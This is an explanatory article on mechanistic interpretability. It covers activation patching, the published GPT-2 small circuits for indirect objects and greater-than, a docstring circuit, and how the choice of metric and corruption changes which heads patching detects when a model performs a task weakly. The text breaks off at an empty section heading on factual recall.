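# Interpreting behaviours that a small language model performs weakly or unreliably

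## Circuits, activation patching and the tasks given to small models

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does in terms of its parts. For language models, the explanation is usually a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim produces some behaviour. A standard way to find a circuit is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Much of this work uses small models, most often GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family that OpenAI released in 2019.

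Small models often perform the behaviour under study only weakly, and different kinds of weakness affect patching results differently. The right answer may score only slightly higher than the wrong one, or it may have a low probability. The model may also fail on many prompts, or do well with one wording and badly with another.

### From text to a prediction

A model like GPT-2 takes in a stretch of text and scores every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2's vocabulary holds about 50,000 of them. The raw scores are the logits. A function known as softmax turns them into probabilities:

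$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The TransformerLens tutorial notebook *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives somebody a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" a logit of 15.35. The gap, called the logit difference or margin, is 2.74, which makes "Mary" $e^{2.74} \approx 15.5$ times as likely as "John" (70% against 4.5%). Most of the remaining probability goes to tokens such as "the" and "them".

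Each token position in the model has its own vector, called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of the token's embedding and its position's embedding. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream is a running sum of the embeddings and the layers' outputs.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. The heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head compares a query vector with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into attention weights, and retrieves a weighted mix of the information at those positions. The MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce the logits.

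The unembedding is linear, so apart from the normalisation step, the margin is a sum of contributions from each component, which can be positive or negative. A margin of one logit can therefore come from a few small contributions of the same sign, or from large ones that nearly cancel.

### Three runs on one sentence

The best-studied task for GPT-2 small is indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. A patching experiment on this sentence takes three runs of the model.

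1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the sentence as it stands and saves every activation. The model favours "Mary".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in a matched sentence in which Mary does the giving. The right answer is now "John". The two sentences are otherwise the same, token for token.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted sentence again but overwrites one activation, say the output of one head at the final "to", with its value from the clean run. Later layers compute from there as usual.

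If the patched run shifts the margin back towards "Mary", that head's output carries information about which name the sentence repeats. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other head, and often for every position.

The method is useful because the two sentences share so much. Components that register that the text is English, or that a name should come next, behave the same way in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in their practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, that a patching result therefore concerns only the difference between the two prompts. With the swap above, the experiment traces which name is the indirect object and where it appears. If the second clause instead contains a third name ("Alice gave a drink to"), no name repeats, so the experiment also picks up components that depend on repetition.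 The two experiments may therefore identify different heads as important, even though they use the same clean sentence.

### Denoising and noising

Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour survives without the component's normal output. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show why the two methods aren't symmetric.

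Consider a circuit with three components, A, B and C, where C reads from A and B and only C affects the output directly. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), denoising A does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but noising A breaks the behaviour. Noising therefore finds all three components, while denoising finds only C. If either input is enough (an OR gate), denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A does nothing, because B is still intact. In this case, denoising finds all three.

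*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved general versions of these claims and added a third arrangement, the ADDER gate, in which the contributions of A and B sum. Either direction of patching recovers an ADDER gate in full. In the paper's experiments on language models, OR gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary. Most automatic circuit-discovery methods rely on noising, so they are liable to miss some of the redundant paths.

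A late component's clean activation already includes the results of everything upstream of it. If A feeds B and B feeds C, patching C alone into the corrupted run restores the right answer even though A and B are still corrupted. A successful denoising patch therefore shows that the information passes through a component, but the model may have computed it much earlier.

Researchers also use two methods related to patching, ablation and path patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution without a matched second run. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant. Path patching replaces only what one component sends to another chosen component, so it separates direct influence from influence that passes through a third head.

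The choice of reference set matters for mean ablation as the choice of corrupted prompt does for patching. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over ordinary indirect-object sentences, every sentence would have repeated a name, and the ablated heads' outputs would still have carried that information.

### The indirect-object circuit

With these tools Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, asking at each stage which heads fed the ones they had already found. They ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. It is easier to follow the information forwards. (A label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, and both counts start at zero.)

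At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal into the residual stream indicating that the token has occurred before, and where. Two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, supply a similar signal indirectly. They rely on previous-token heads to copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it, where the induction heads can match it.

The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for subject) then carry the signal from the second "John" to the final "to". There it enters the queries of the name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and turns their attention away from "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit. Of the last two of the seven classes, one lowers the correct answer's logit and the other takes over when researchers knock out the name movers.

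The S-inhibition heads could pass on the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") or its location ("avoid the fourth word"). Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals were inverted. Before patching, the model favoured the correct name by an average margin of 3.55. The margin fell to 1.77 with the identity signal inverted, to −0.99 with the location signal inverted, and to −3.16 with both inverted. A negative margin means that the model on average preferred the repeated name. Inverting the location signal had the larger effect, which suggests that the heads mainly pass on where the repeated name is.

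The position information in the S-inhibition heads fairly clearly comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those earlier heads with an altered location for the name did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its location did less than 8% as much.

Part of the evidence for the name movers comes from a separate test of copying. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's output weights as if the head attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

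Faithfulness, the usual measure of how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for, compares the whole model with the circuit run while everything else is ablated. With the other attention heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's average margin. That is a good score, but there are two reasons to treat it with caution. First, the experiments left the MLPs intact, and the model can't do the task when every MLP after the first layer is removed, so the 26 heads account only for the attention part. Second, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and although the two degraded together for most choices of heads, a greedy search found sets whose removal drove the two margins apart by as much as 3.09 logits, nearly the size of the original margin. The circuit is evidently missing some of what the full model does in those conditions.

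### What small models make possible, and what they cost

This work required many runs, but each run of GPT-2 small takes little compute. Patching each of its 144 heads in turn takes 144 runs for each pair of prompts, and testing every pair of heads takes 10,296.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested both and then searched all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, on 2,048 prompt pairs, for the smallest set whose outputs at the last token, when taken from a second sentence, make the model prefer that sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needs three heads. Five other models with the same architecture, which share one training recipe and differ from one another only in random seed, need two each. The study found that all six perform the task almost perfectly, so similar performance does not guarantee a similar circuit. Only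 an exhaustive search could establish that no pair of heads suffices in GPT-2 small.

Such a search is possible in larger models but takes more compute. In instruction-tuned models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions to rule out all pairs of heads for a single model and task, and each run takes more compute in a larger model. Some researchers instead simplify the task and the model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies a stripped-down version of the task in a model with no MLPs.

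Fewer tasks are worth studying in small models. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a set of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each, and a measure of success, but does not require the model to perform the task well. Researchers often have to search for material that suits the model. The blog post *we found an neuron in gpt 2* describes a search for a prompt on which a GPT-2 model would confidently predict "an", which was difficult, perhaps because smaller models fall back on the more common "a". The prompt that worked, with a probability of 64%, was about picking fruit from an apple tree, and it needed an earlier sentence about a pear tree to keep the model from continuing with something like "picked up". Even on the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small is not entirely reliable. One audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*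 (2026), puts its accuracy at 79.7%, well below other counts.

When a model performs a task badly, patching still returns a number for every head, but the number is harder to interpret. A small margin in favour of the right answer can be matched in size by effects unrelated to the mechanism under study, whereas it is reasonable to suppose that most of a large margin comes from that mechanism. According to TransformerLens, for example, a fixed bias at the end of GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", regardless of the prompt. A margin of one logit on a prompt whose right answer is "John" could therefore come entirely from that bias.

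Low accuracy raises a different concern, because a circuit that reproduces a model's correct answers can still fail to reproduce its errors. Zhang and colleagues compared several indirect-object circuits with GPT-2 small, prompt by prompt, under mean ablation. The circuits made the same choice as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. It is therefore unclear what a patching result describes when the model barely does the task.

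## How well GPT-2 performs the standard tasks

Whether a model can do a task depends on how the researcher defines success. A behaviour can be weak because it has a small margin, a low answer probability (the probability of the correct token out of the whole vocabulary) or low accuracy. It can also be inconsistent, with large differences between prompts or wordings that an average can hide.

Accuracy has two common definitions. Pairwise accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer outscores a chosen wrong answer, and top-1 accuracy is the share on which it outscores every other token. The chance level is 50% for pairwise accuracy and almost zero for top-1 accuracy, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens to choose from.

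A model can score well on one measure and poorly on another. A model with a margin of 0.2 logits on every prompt has perfect pairwise accuracy, even though it makes the correct answer only 1.2 times as likely as the wrong one. If the margin instead averages 1 logit but is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the model picks the wrong answer on 31% of prompts. The margin doesn't determine the probability of the correct answer in either case, because a third token may outscore both candidates.

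Researchers often reuse the same few tasks. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared versions of the method on indirect object identification, a greater-than task and the completion of Python docstrings, among others, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) still uses all three. Researchers mostly study harder tasks in larger models. The interpretability benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes arithmetic and multiple-choice questions as well as indirect object identification, but it reports GPT-2 results only for indirect object identification, presumably because GPT-2 does too badly on the other tasks.

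### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts. The model ranked the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of them and gave the correct name a mean probability of 49%. The correct name's logit was higher than the repeated name's by 3.56 on average, and a margin of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$).

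On a prompt with exactly these average values, GPT-2 would give "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" about 1.4%, with the remaining half going to other tokens. This is only a rough picture of its behaviour across many prompts, because averages don't combine exactly this way. Much of the remaining half goes to valid continuations, such as "the" or "them" after "John gave a drink to", which lower the answer probability.

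The sentence about the bottle of milk in the previous section shows how much the two measures can differ. Its margin of 2.74 is below the task average, but its answer probability of 70% is well above average. It would rank in the weaker half of prompts by margin but probably in the stronger half by probability.

Most circuit studies of the task are about how the model chooses between the two names. On ordinary prompts, GPT-2 small makes that choice almost perfectly, and its margin isn't small. The behaviour looks weak only by stricter measures, such as the probability of the answer or accuracy under greedy decoding, which requires the correct name to be more probable than every other token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% accuracy under greedy decoding.

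GPT-2 chooses the correct name less reliably when an added sentence repeats that name. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk. The mean margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, the answer probability fell from 49% to 36%, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts. The extra length does not explain the drop, because when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the margin hardly changed (3.64), the answer probability rose to 59%, and the model preferred the wrong name on only 0.4% of prompts.

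If margins follow a normal distribution, a mean of 3.55 with 0.7% of prompts below zero implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 logits across prompts. For the prompts that repeat "Mary", the same calculation gives about 1.7. The spread is slightly larger, but the lower mean accounts for most of the increase in prompts below zero, because a mean of 1.23 with the original spread would already put about 20% of them there.

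Similar changes in wording can also have effects of quite different sizes. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on 200 prompts of each kind and found a mean margin of 3.48 on ordinary prompts, 2.12 with one extra mention of the correct name, and 1.23 with two. One extra mention reduced the margin by 1.4 logits with their templates and by 2.3 with Wang and colleagues' templates.

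The paper adds that a margin of this size means the model prefers the correct name about 89% of the time. This seems to confuse two kinds of weakness. Converting the mean margin into a probability between the two names gives $1/(1+e^{-2.12}) \approx 0.89$, which is the correct name's share of the two names' probability on a typical prompt, not the share of prompts on which the model prefers it. A model that gave the correct name 89% of that probability on every prompt would have a pairwise accuracy of 100%.

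Nainani and colleagues also ran the original indirect-object circuit on the three kinds of prompt, with everything outside it mean-ablated. The circuit's margin changed little: it was 3.12 on ordinary prompts, 2.72 with one extra "Mary" and 3.17 with two. On the last kind, its margin was 2.6 times that of the whole model, so the circuit describes the model's behaviour there poorly.

This happens because of the ablation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". But the circuit test removes every input to the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John". The circuit can therefore mark only "John" as repeated, and "John" is always the wrong answer. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads, with extra connections from other tokens. The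 original circuit had matched the model on ordinary prompts, where those connections make little difference.

### Greater-than

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied mathematical ability in GPT-2 small. Much larger models still struggled with mathematics at the time, so the researchers designed a task that was easy enough for GPT-2 small. The model receives an unfinished sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 32 is correct. The prompt supplies the century, and most start years leave many correct answers.

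Hanna and colleagues also had to work around GPT-2's vocabulary, which splits most years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", but treats some common years, such as 1700, as a single token. In ordinary text, the token "17" would therefore never be followed by "00", so a test that counted "00" as a possible answer would be unfair. They left out these single-token years. They also left out the first and last remaining start years of each century, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer. They then generated 10,000 sentences from 120 nouns that can have a duration, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage".

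With so many correct answers, a margin between two tokens would miss most of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues used two other measures, where $YY$ stands for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the two-digit number $y$:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

GPT-2 small had a mean probability difference of 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3%) and a mean cutoff sharpness of 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2%). Both measures can range from −100% to 100%.

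The first figure means that valid years received between 82% and 91% of the probability on average. They received 91% if all the probability went to two-digit numbers, and 82% if invalid years received none and other tokens received the rest. The model did even better when measured by accuracy. Its highest-scoring token was a valid year on every prompt, and 98.6% of its five highest-scoring tokens were valid years.

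A model could get these scores without comparing any numbers, though. No start year ends in more than 98, so a model that always answered "99" would have perfect accuracy and a probability difference of 100%. But its cutoff sharpness, which measures how much the probability jumps at the start year, would be zero for nearly every start year.

A score of 6.0% is not poor for this task. It compares the probabilities of only two of a hundred possible numbers, and GPT-2 small places most of its probability on the 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because its training text seldom mentions longer wars or pilgrimages. If it spread 90% evenly over those years, each would get between 4.5% and 6%, so even a perfectly clean cutoff would score at most 6%. The scores are inconsistent, though, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. Some of that variation probably comes from the task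 itself, since 97 answers are valid after a start year ending in 02 but only one is valid after 98.

#### The circuit

Hanna and colleagues made corrupted prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally promotes years after 1732 then promotes years after 1701, many of which are wrong for the original sentence. They used path patching to work backwards from the logits and found a circuit in two parts. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and copy it to the final position, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it to raise the scores of later years.

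Of the four MLPs, MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years above the start year, and MLP 11 promotes roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8 acts mostly through these three. Corrupting its contribution to them lowered performance by 39%, while corrupting its direct contribution to the logits lowered it by 14%.

No single neuron in MLP 10 can perform the comparison, because each neuron raises or lowers the scores of output tokens in a fixed pattern that its activation only scales, while the correct pattern changes with the start year. The combined effects of the ten most important neurons roughly approximate greater-than, and larger groups approximate it more closely.

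To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues sent the original prompts through it and the corrupted prompts through the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, which the paper gives as 89.5% of the original (the rounded figures give 89.0%). Cutoff sharpness rose to 8%, above the whole model's 6%, so some parts of the model outside the circuit must make the cutoff less sharp. When they swapped the two sets of prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

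That last figure is well below the roughly −2% that a model would average by spreading its probability evenly over the hundred two-digit numbers. With a corrupted circuit, GPT-2 small appears to still compute greater-than, but as if the start year ended in 01, so it favours years before the real start year.

How the MLPs compare the years is less clear. The model's internal representations of the start years lie in numerical order, which could be a basis for comparing them, but removing the main dimensions of that ordering had little effect. Even erasing all the information about the start year that a linear readout could recover from the heads' output left a probability difference of 64.7%. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies between memorised answers and a general grasp of numbers.

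#### Other prompts, same circuit

GPT-2 small had a probability difference of at least 69% on three related prompts. One gave a start and an end year in different words, one gave a price range ("ranges from \$ 17YY to \$ 17"), and one was a rising list of years. The original circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on the first and 88.9% on the second, but only 67.8% on the list. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised recovery on the list to 90.3%.

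GPT-2's greater-than circuit also operates on prompts where it produces wrong answers. In "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be an earlier year, but the model predicts a later one. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count downwards. The circuit accounts for over 90% of the behaviour on both prompts, and corrupting parts of it improves the answers. Accuracy on these prompts is low, but the behaviour is consistent and has a clear mechanism.

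GPT-2 small also fails on the prompt "1732 is smaller than 17". It repeats "32", although the greater-than circuit could have solved the problem. Path patching showed that the model relies on a different set of heads and MLPs for this prompt. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this failure from the previous two.

Hanna and colleagues advise researchers to pick a task that their model can solve, since otherwise "there may be no circuit". They write that the model should at least behave consistently, even if its answers aren't quite right. GPT-2 meets that lower standard on the prompts with reversed years, which suggests that consistency matters more than correctness. A researcher can trace a consistent error as easily as a consistent success, provided the metric measures what the model does rather than what it should do.

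### Python docstrings

In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) made their task harder, whereas Hanna and colleagues made theirs easy. Their model has four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and its training data included Python code. A docstring is a description at the top of a Python function, and in one common style it lists the function's arguments in order, each after the marker ":param". If a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has already covered "load" and "size", the next name should be "files". The model predicts the correct name about 75% of the time.

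The model could find that answer by looking up which argument follows "size" in the definition, by counting lines and taking the third argument, or by ruling out the names that the docstring has already used. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model uses at least the first two methods. To isolate the first, they added extra names to the definition so that the other methods no longer gave the right answer.

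Performance dropped, as the researchers expected. Accuracy fell to 56%, with a mean margin of only 0.5 logits, though this is still much better than the 17% expected from guessing. They accepted the small margin and middling accuracy in order to study one method on its own.

The margin of 0.5 is not directly comparable with the 3.56 for indirect objects, because Heimersheim and Janiak compared the correct name with whichever wrong argument name scored highest on each run, while the indirect-object task always uses the repeated name as the wrong answer. If the scores were random, the correct name would usually lose to the best of several rivals, and the average margin would be negative. A margin of 0.5 is therefore better than chance, but it makes the correct name only about 1.6 times as likely as its closest rival on a typical prompt ($e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$).

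Patching still produced an interpretable circuit. Two heads in the last layer, 3.0 and 3.6, copy an argument name from the definition to the output. They attend to all the argument names, but about twice as strongly to the correct one, which is consistent with the model getting the answer right without much confidence.

With every other head patched from corrupted prompts, the circuit's eight heads reached 42% accuracy, three quarters of the full model's 56%. Guessing would give 17%, however, so the gain over chance is a better measure of how much of the behaviour the circuit explains. The circuit keeps 25 of the 39 percentage points that the full model gains over chance, or about 64%.

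### Scores and chance levels

How good a score near 50% is depends on the task's chance level. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, correctly answered 49.0% of Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts, such as one about the location of the Eiffel Tower. That is far above chance because the model has no short list of options to guess from. On indirect objects, 49% pairwise accuracy would be no better than chance.

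The table compares the main scores with what a model would get by guessing. For greater-than, guessing means giving each number from 00 to 99 the same probability, assuming start years are spread evenly from 02 to 98. For margins, it means random scores.

| Task | Model | Metric | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Mean margin | 3.56 logits | 0 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Pairwise accuracy | 99.3% | 50% |
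| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Mean answer probability | 49% | about 0.002% |
| Indirect object, correct name repeated | GPT-2 small | Mean margin | 1.23 logits | 0 |
| Indirect object, correct name repeated | GPT-2 small | Pairwise accuracy | 76.6% | 50% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Probability difference | 81.7% | about −2% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Cutoff sharpness | 6.0% | 0% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Top-1 accuracy (any valid year) | 100% | about 49% |
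| Docstring, extra arguments | 4-layer attention-only | Accuracy | 56% | 17% |
| Docstring, extra arguments | 4-layer attention-only | Mean margin over best wrong name | 0.5 logits | below 0 |
| Factual recall | GPT-2 XL | Accuracy | 49.0% | close to 0% |

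## What logit difference, probability and accuracy each register

To measure what a patch does, a researcher has to reduce the model's 50,000 or so output scores to a single number, the metric. The patching effect is the change in that number. Two researchers who patch the same head on the same prompts can disagree about whether the head matters because they chose different metrics. Small margins and low answer probabilities make such disagreement more likely.

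### Definitions

Let $z_r$ and $p_r$ be the logit and the probability of the correct answer, and $z_w$ and $p_w$ those of the chosen wrong answer. The logit difference is

$$m = z_r - z_w = \log\frac{p_r}{p_w}$$

The two forms are equal because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. The answer probability keeps that denominator, so it and its logarithm depend on every logit in the vocabulary:

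$$\log p_r = z_r - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The rank of the correct answer is the number of tokens with a higher logit. Top-1 accuracy requires a rank of zero, and pairwise accuracy requires a positive $m$.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. If the model's output distribution is $P$ in the clean run and $Q$ in some other run, then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

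The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, regardless of which tokens have gained or lost probability. In a denoising experiment, the patching effect is how much the patch reduces the divergence from the clean run.

| Metric | Continuous | Linear in the logits | Unchanged if both answers rise equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
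| Log probability | Yes | Nearly, while the answer is improbable | No |
| Probability | Yes | No | No |
| Pairwise accuracy | No | No | Yes |
| Top-1 accuracy, rank | No | No | No |
| KL divergence | Yes | No | No |

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the logit difference suits transformers because the residual stream is a sum. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do. A head can't as easily multiply the logit difference by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points of probability, because those effects depend on what the rest of the model contributes to the output.

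The last column of the table matters because some components raise both answers. If a head boosts every name equally, it raises the probability of "Mary" after "John gave a drink to" but doesn't affect the choice between Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda don't want to count such a head as part of the indirect-object circuit, and the logit difference excludes it.

When there are several wrong answers, the researcher also has to choose what to subtract from the correct answer's logit. The docstring study in the previous section used the logit of the highest-scoring wrong name on each run. That margin isn't strictly linear, because a patch can change which wrong name scores highest. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), which studies questions with four options, instead compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean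 logit of all four. This measure also detects components that help by lowering the wrong options' logits.

### One logit at three margins

Suppose a component adds 1 logit to the margin $m$ and only two answers are possible, so $p_r = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The component's effect on probability and accuracy depends on what the margin would be without it.

| Margin | Probability | Change in log probability | KL divergence, before to after | Chosen answer |
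|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 4.7% to 11.9% | +0.92 | 0.031 | Wrong both times |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 37.8% to 62.2% | +0.50 | 0.122 | Wrong, then right |
| 3 to 4 | 95.3% to 98.2% | +0.03 | 0.017 | Right both times |

The component changes the logit difference by the same amount in every row, but its effect on probability is about eight times as large in the middle row as in the bottom one. This is because the slope of the probability curve, $p_r(1-p_r)$, is largest at 50% and approaches zero at both ends. Log probability avoids this shrinking effect only at the low end. Accuracy changes only in the middle row.

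For a behaviour with a small margin, probability and accuracy exaggerate the effect of whatever pushes the model over the threshold. For a behaviour with a very negative margin, or a very low answer probability, they hide components that change the logit difference just as much. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1%, adding 1 to its logit raises the probability to about 0.27%, which is easy to lose among the effects of other heads. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

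The same problem affects averages. Suppose one head adds 1 logit on prompts where the model is undecided, and another adds 1 logit on prompts where it is nearly certain. Both contribute equally to the mean margin, but the first has a far larger effect on the mean probability. A ranking of heads by their effect on probability therefore depends partly on how certain the model already is on the prompts where each head acts.

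The indirect-object figures from the previous section show how much this can matter for accuracy. If margins again follow a normal distribution, removing a component that contributes exactly 1 logit on every prompt would lower pairwise accuracy from 99.3% to about 96% on ordinary prompts, where the mean margin is 3.55. On prompts that repeat the correct name, where the mean is 1.23, accuracy would fall from 76.6% to about 55%. Measured by accuracy, the component would look about seven times as important on the weaker behaviour.

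Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The rank of the correct answer changes sharply near layer 15, as its logit passes those of the last tokens ranked above it, and hardly changes at other layers. Near layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in probability. Soon afterwards, both probability and log probability level off, although the model's confidence could still increase a great deal. Which layer appears important therefore depends on the metric.

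### The indirect-object heads under three metrics

Zhang and Nanda compared logit difference, probability and KL divergence on 500 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small. They also compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Token replacement swaps a key word for a similar one. Here it replaced the subject's second mention with the indirect object ("Mary gave a drink to"). Gaussian noise keeps the words but adds random numbers to the embedding of the subject's second mention, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings.

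They then patched each head's clean output into the corrupted run, at all positions at once. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean effect.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
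| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every detected head belongs to the published circuit, but none of the six combinations of method and metric finds more than eight of its 26 heads. All six miss heads 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three name movers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites later work with the same result, in which different combinations detect different incomplete sets of heads.

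Under token replacement, the metrics disagree about only one head, 11.10, which lowers the score of the correct answer. The original indirect object has a probability of just 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. The detection threshold is a drop of 0.027. Patching head 11.10 lowers the probability by 0.022, so the head goes undetected even though it removes most of the 0.03. With noise, the name has a probability of 0.13 in the corrupted run, so a patch can lower it further, and both heads that hurt the correct answer pass the threshold.

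Zhang and Nanda confirmed this explanation by replacing all three names with unrelated ones, which left the original indirect object with a probability of only 0.0005. Both harmful heads were still detectable using the logit difference, but neither was using probability. For this reason, they recommend against using probability as a metric.

Probability can also miss beneficial heads. In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda kept the second mention of the subject and replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones. Patching found all three name movers and both harmful heads using logit difference, only the three name movers using KL divergence, and only head 9.9 using probability. The right name probably starts with a low probability here too, because the corrupted sentence no longer contains it. A head then has to raise the name's logit a long way before the name's probability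 changes noticeably. When Zhang and Nanda instead added noise to the same two names, patching found all three name movers using probability.

#### Noise and replacement

The choice of corruption can matter more than the choice of metric. With noise as the corruption, head 0.10 appears to hurt performance on two of the metrics, although Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's normal attention pattern largely disappears under noise. It is an early head, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.

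Noise also disrupts the name movers' attention. On clean prompts, they give 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the names' roles switched, but under noise they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovers the full margin after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is the clean level) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). This suggests that noise breaks parts of the mechanism as well as removing information, so Zhang and Nanda prefer token replacement.

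#### A task with a small margin

Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on the docstring task, where the mean margin is only 0.5 logits. They patched each head at each position on 200 prompts, replacing the correct argument name with a random word. Using logit difference, they found seven heads, three at the position of that argument name and four at the end of the prompt. They found three heads using KL divergence and only two using probability, all at the end of the prompt.

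Heads 3.0 and 3.6, which copy the argument name to the output, appeared under every metric and both corruptions. Whether other heads appeared depended on the metric. A researcher who used probability would have found only the last step of the mechanism and none of the heads that feed it. But finding more heads doesn't necessarily make a metric better. With noise, logit difference found fourteen combinations of head and position, including four harmful ones, and Zhang and Nanda call these results noisy.

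The metrics differed less on the greater-than task. When start years were replaced by 01, all three metrics picked out heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, and logit difference and KL divergence also picked out head 6.9. Using noise instead gave a mostly different set of heads that disagreed with the published circuit.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

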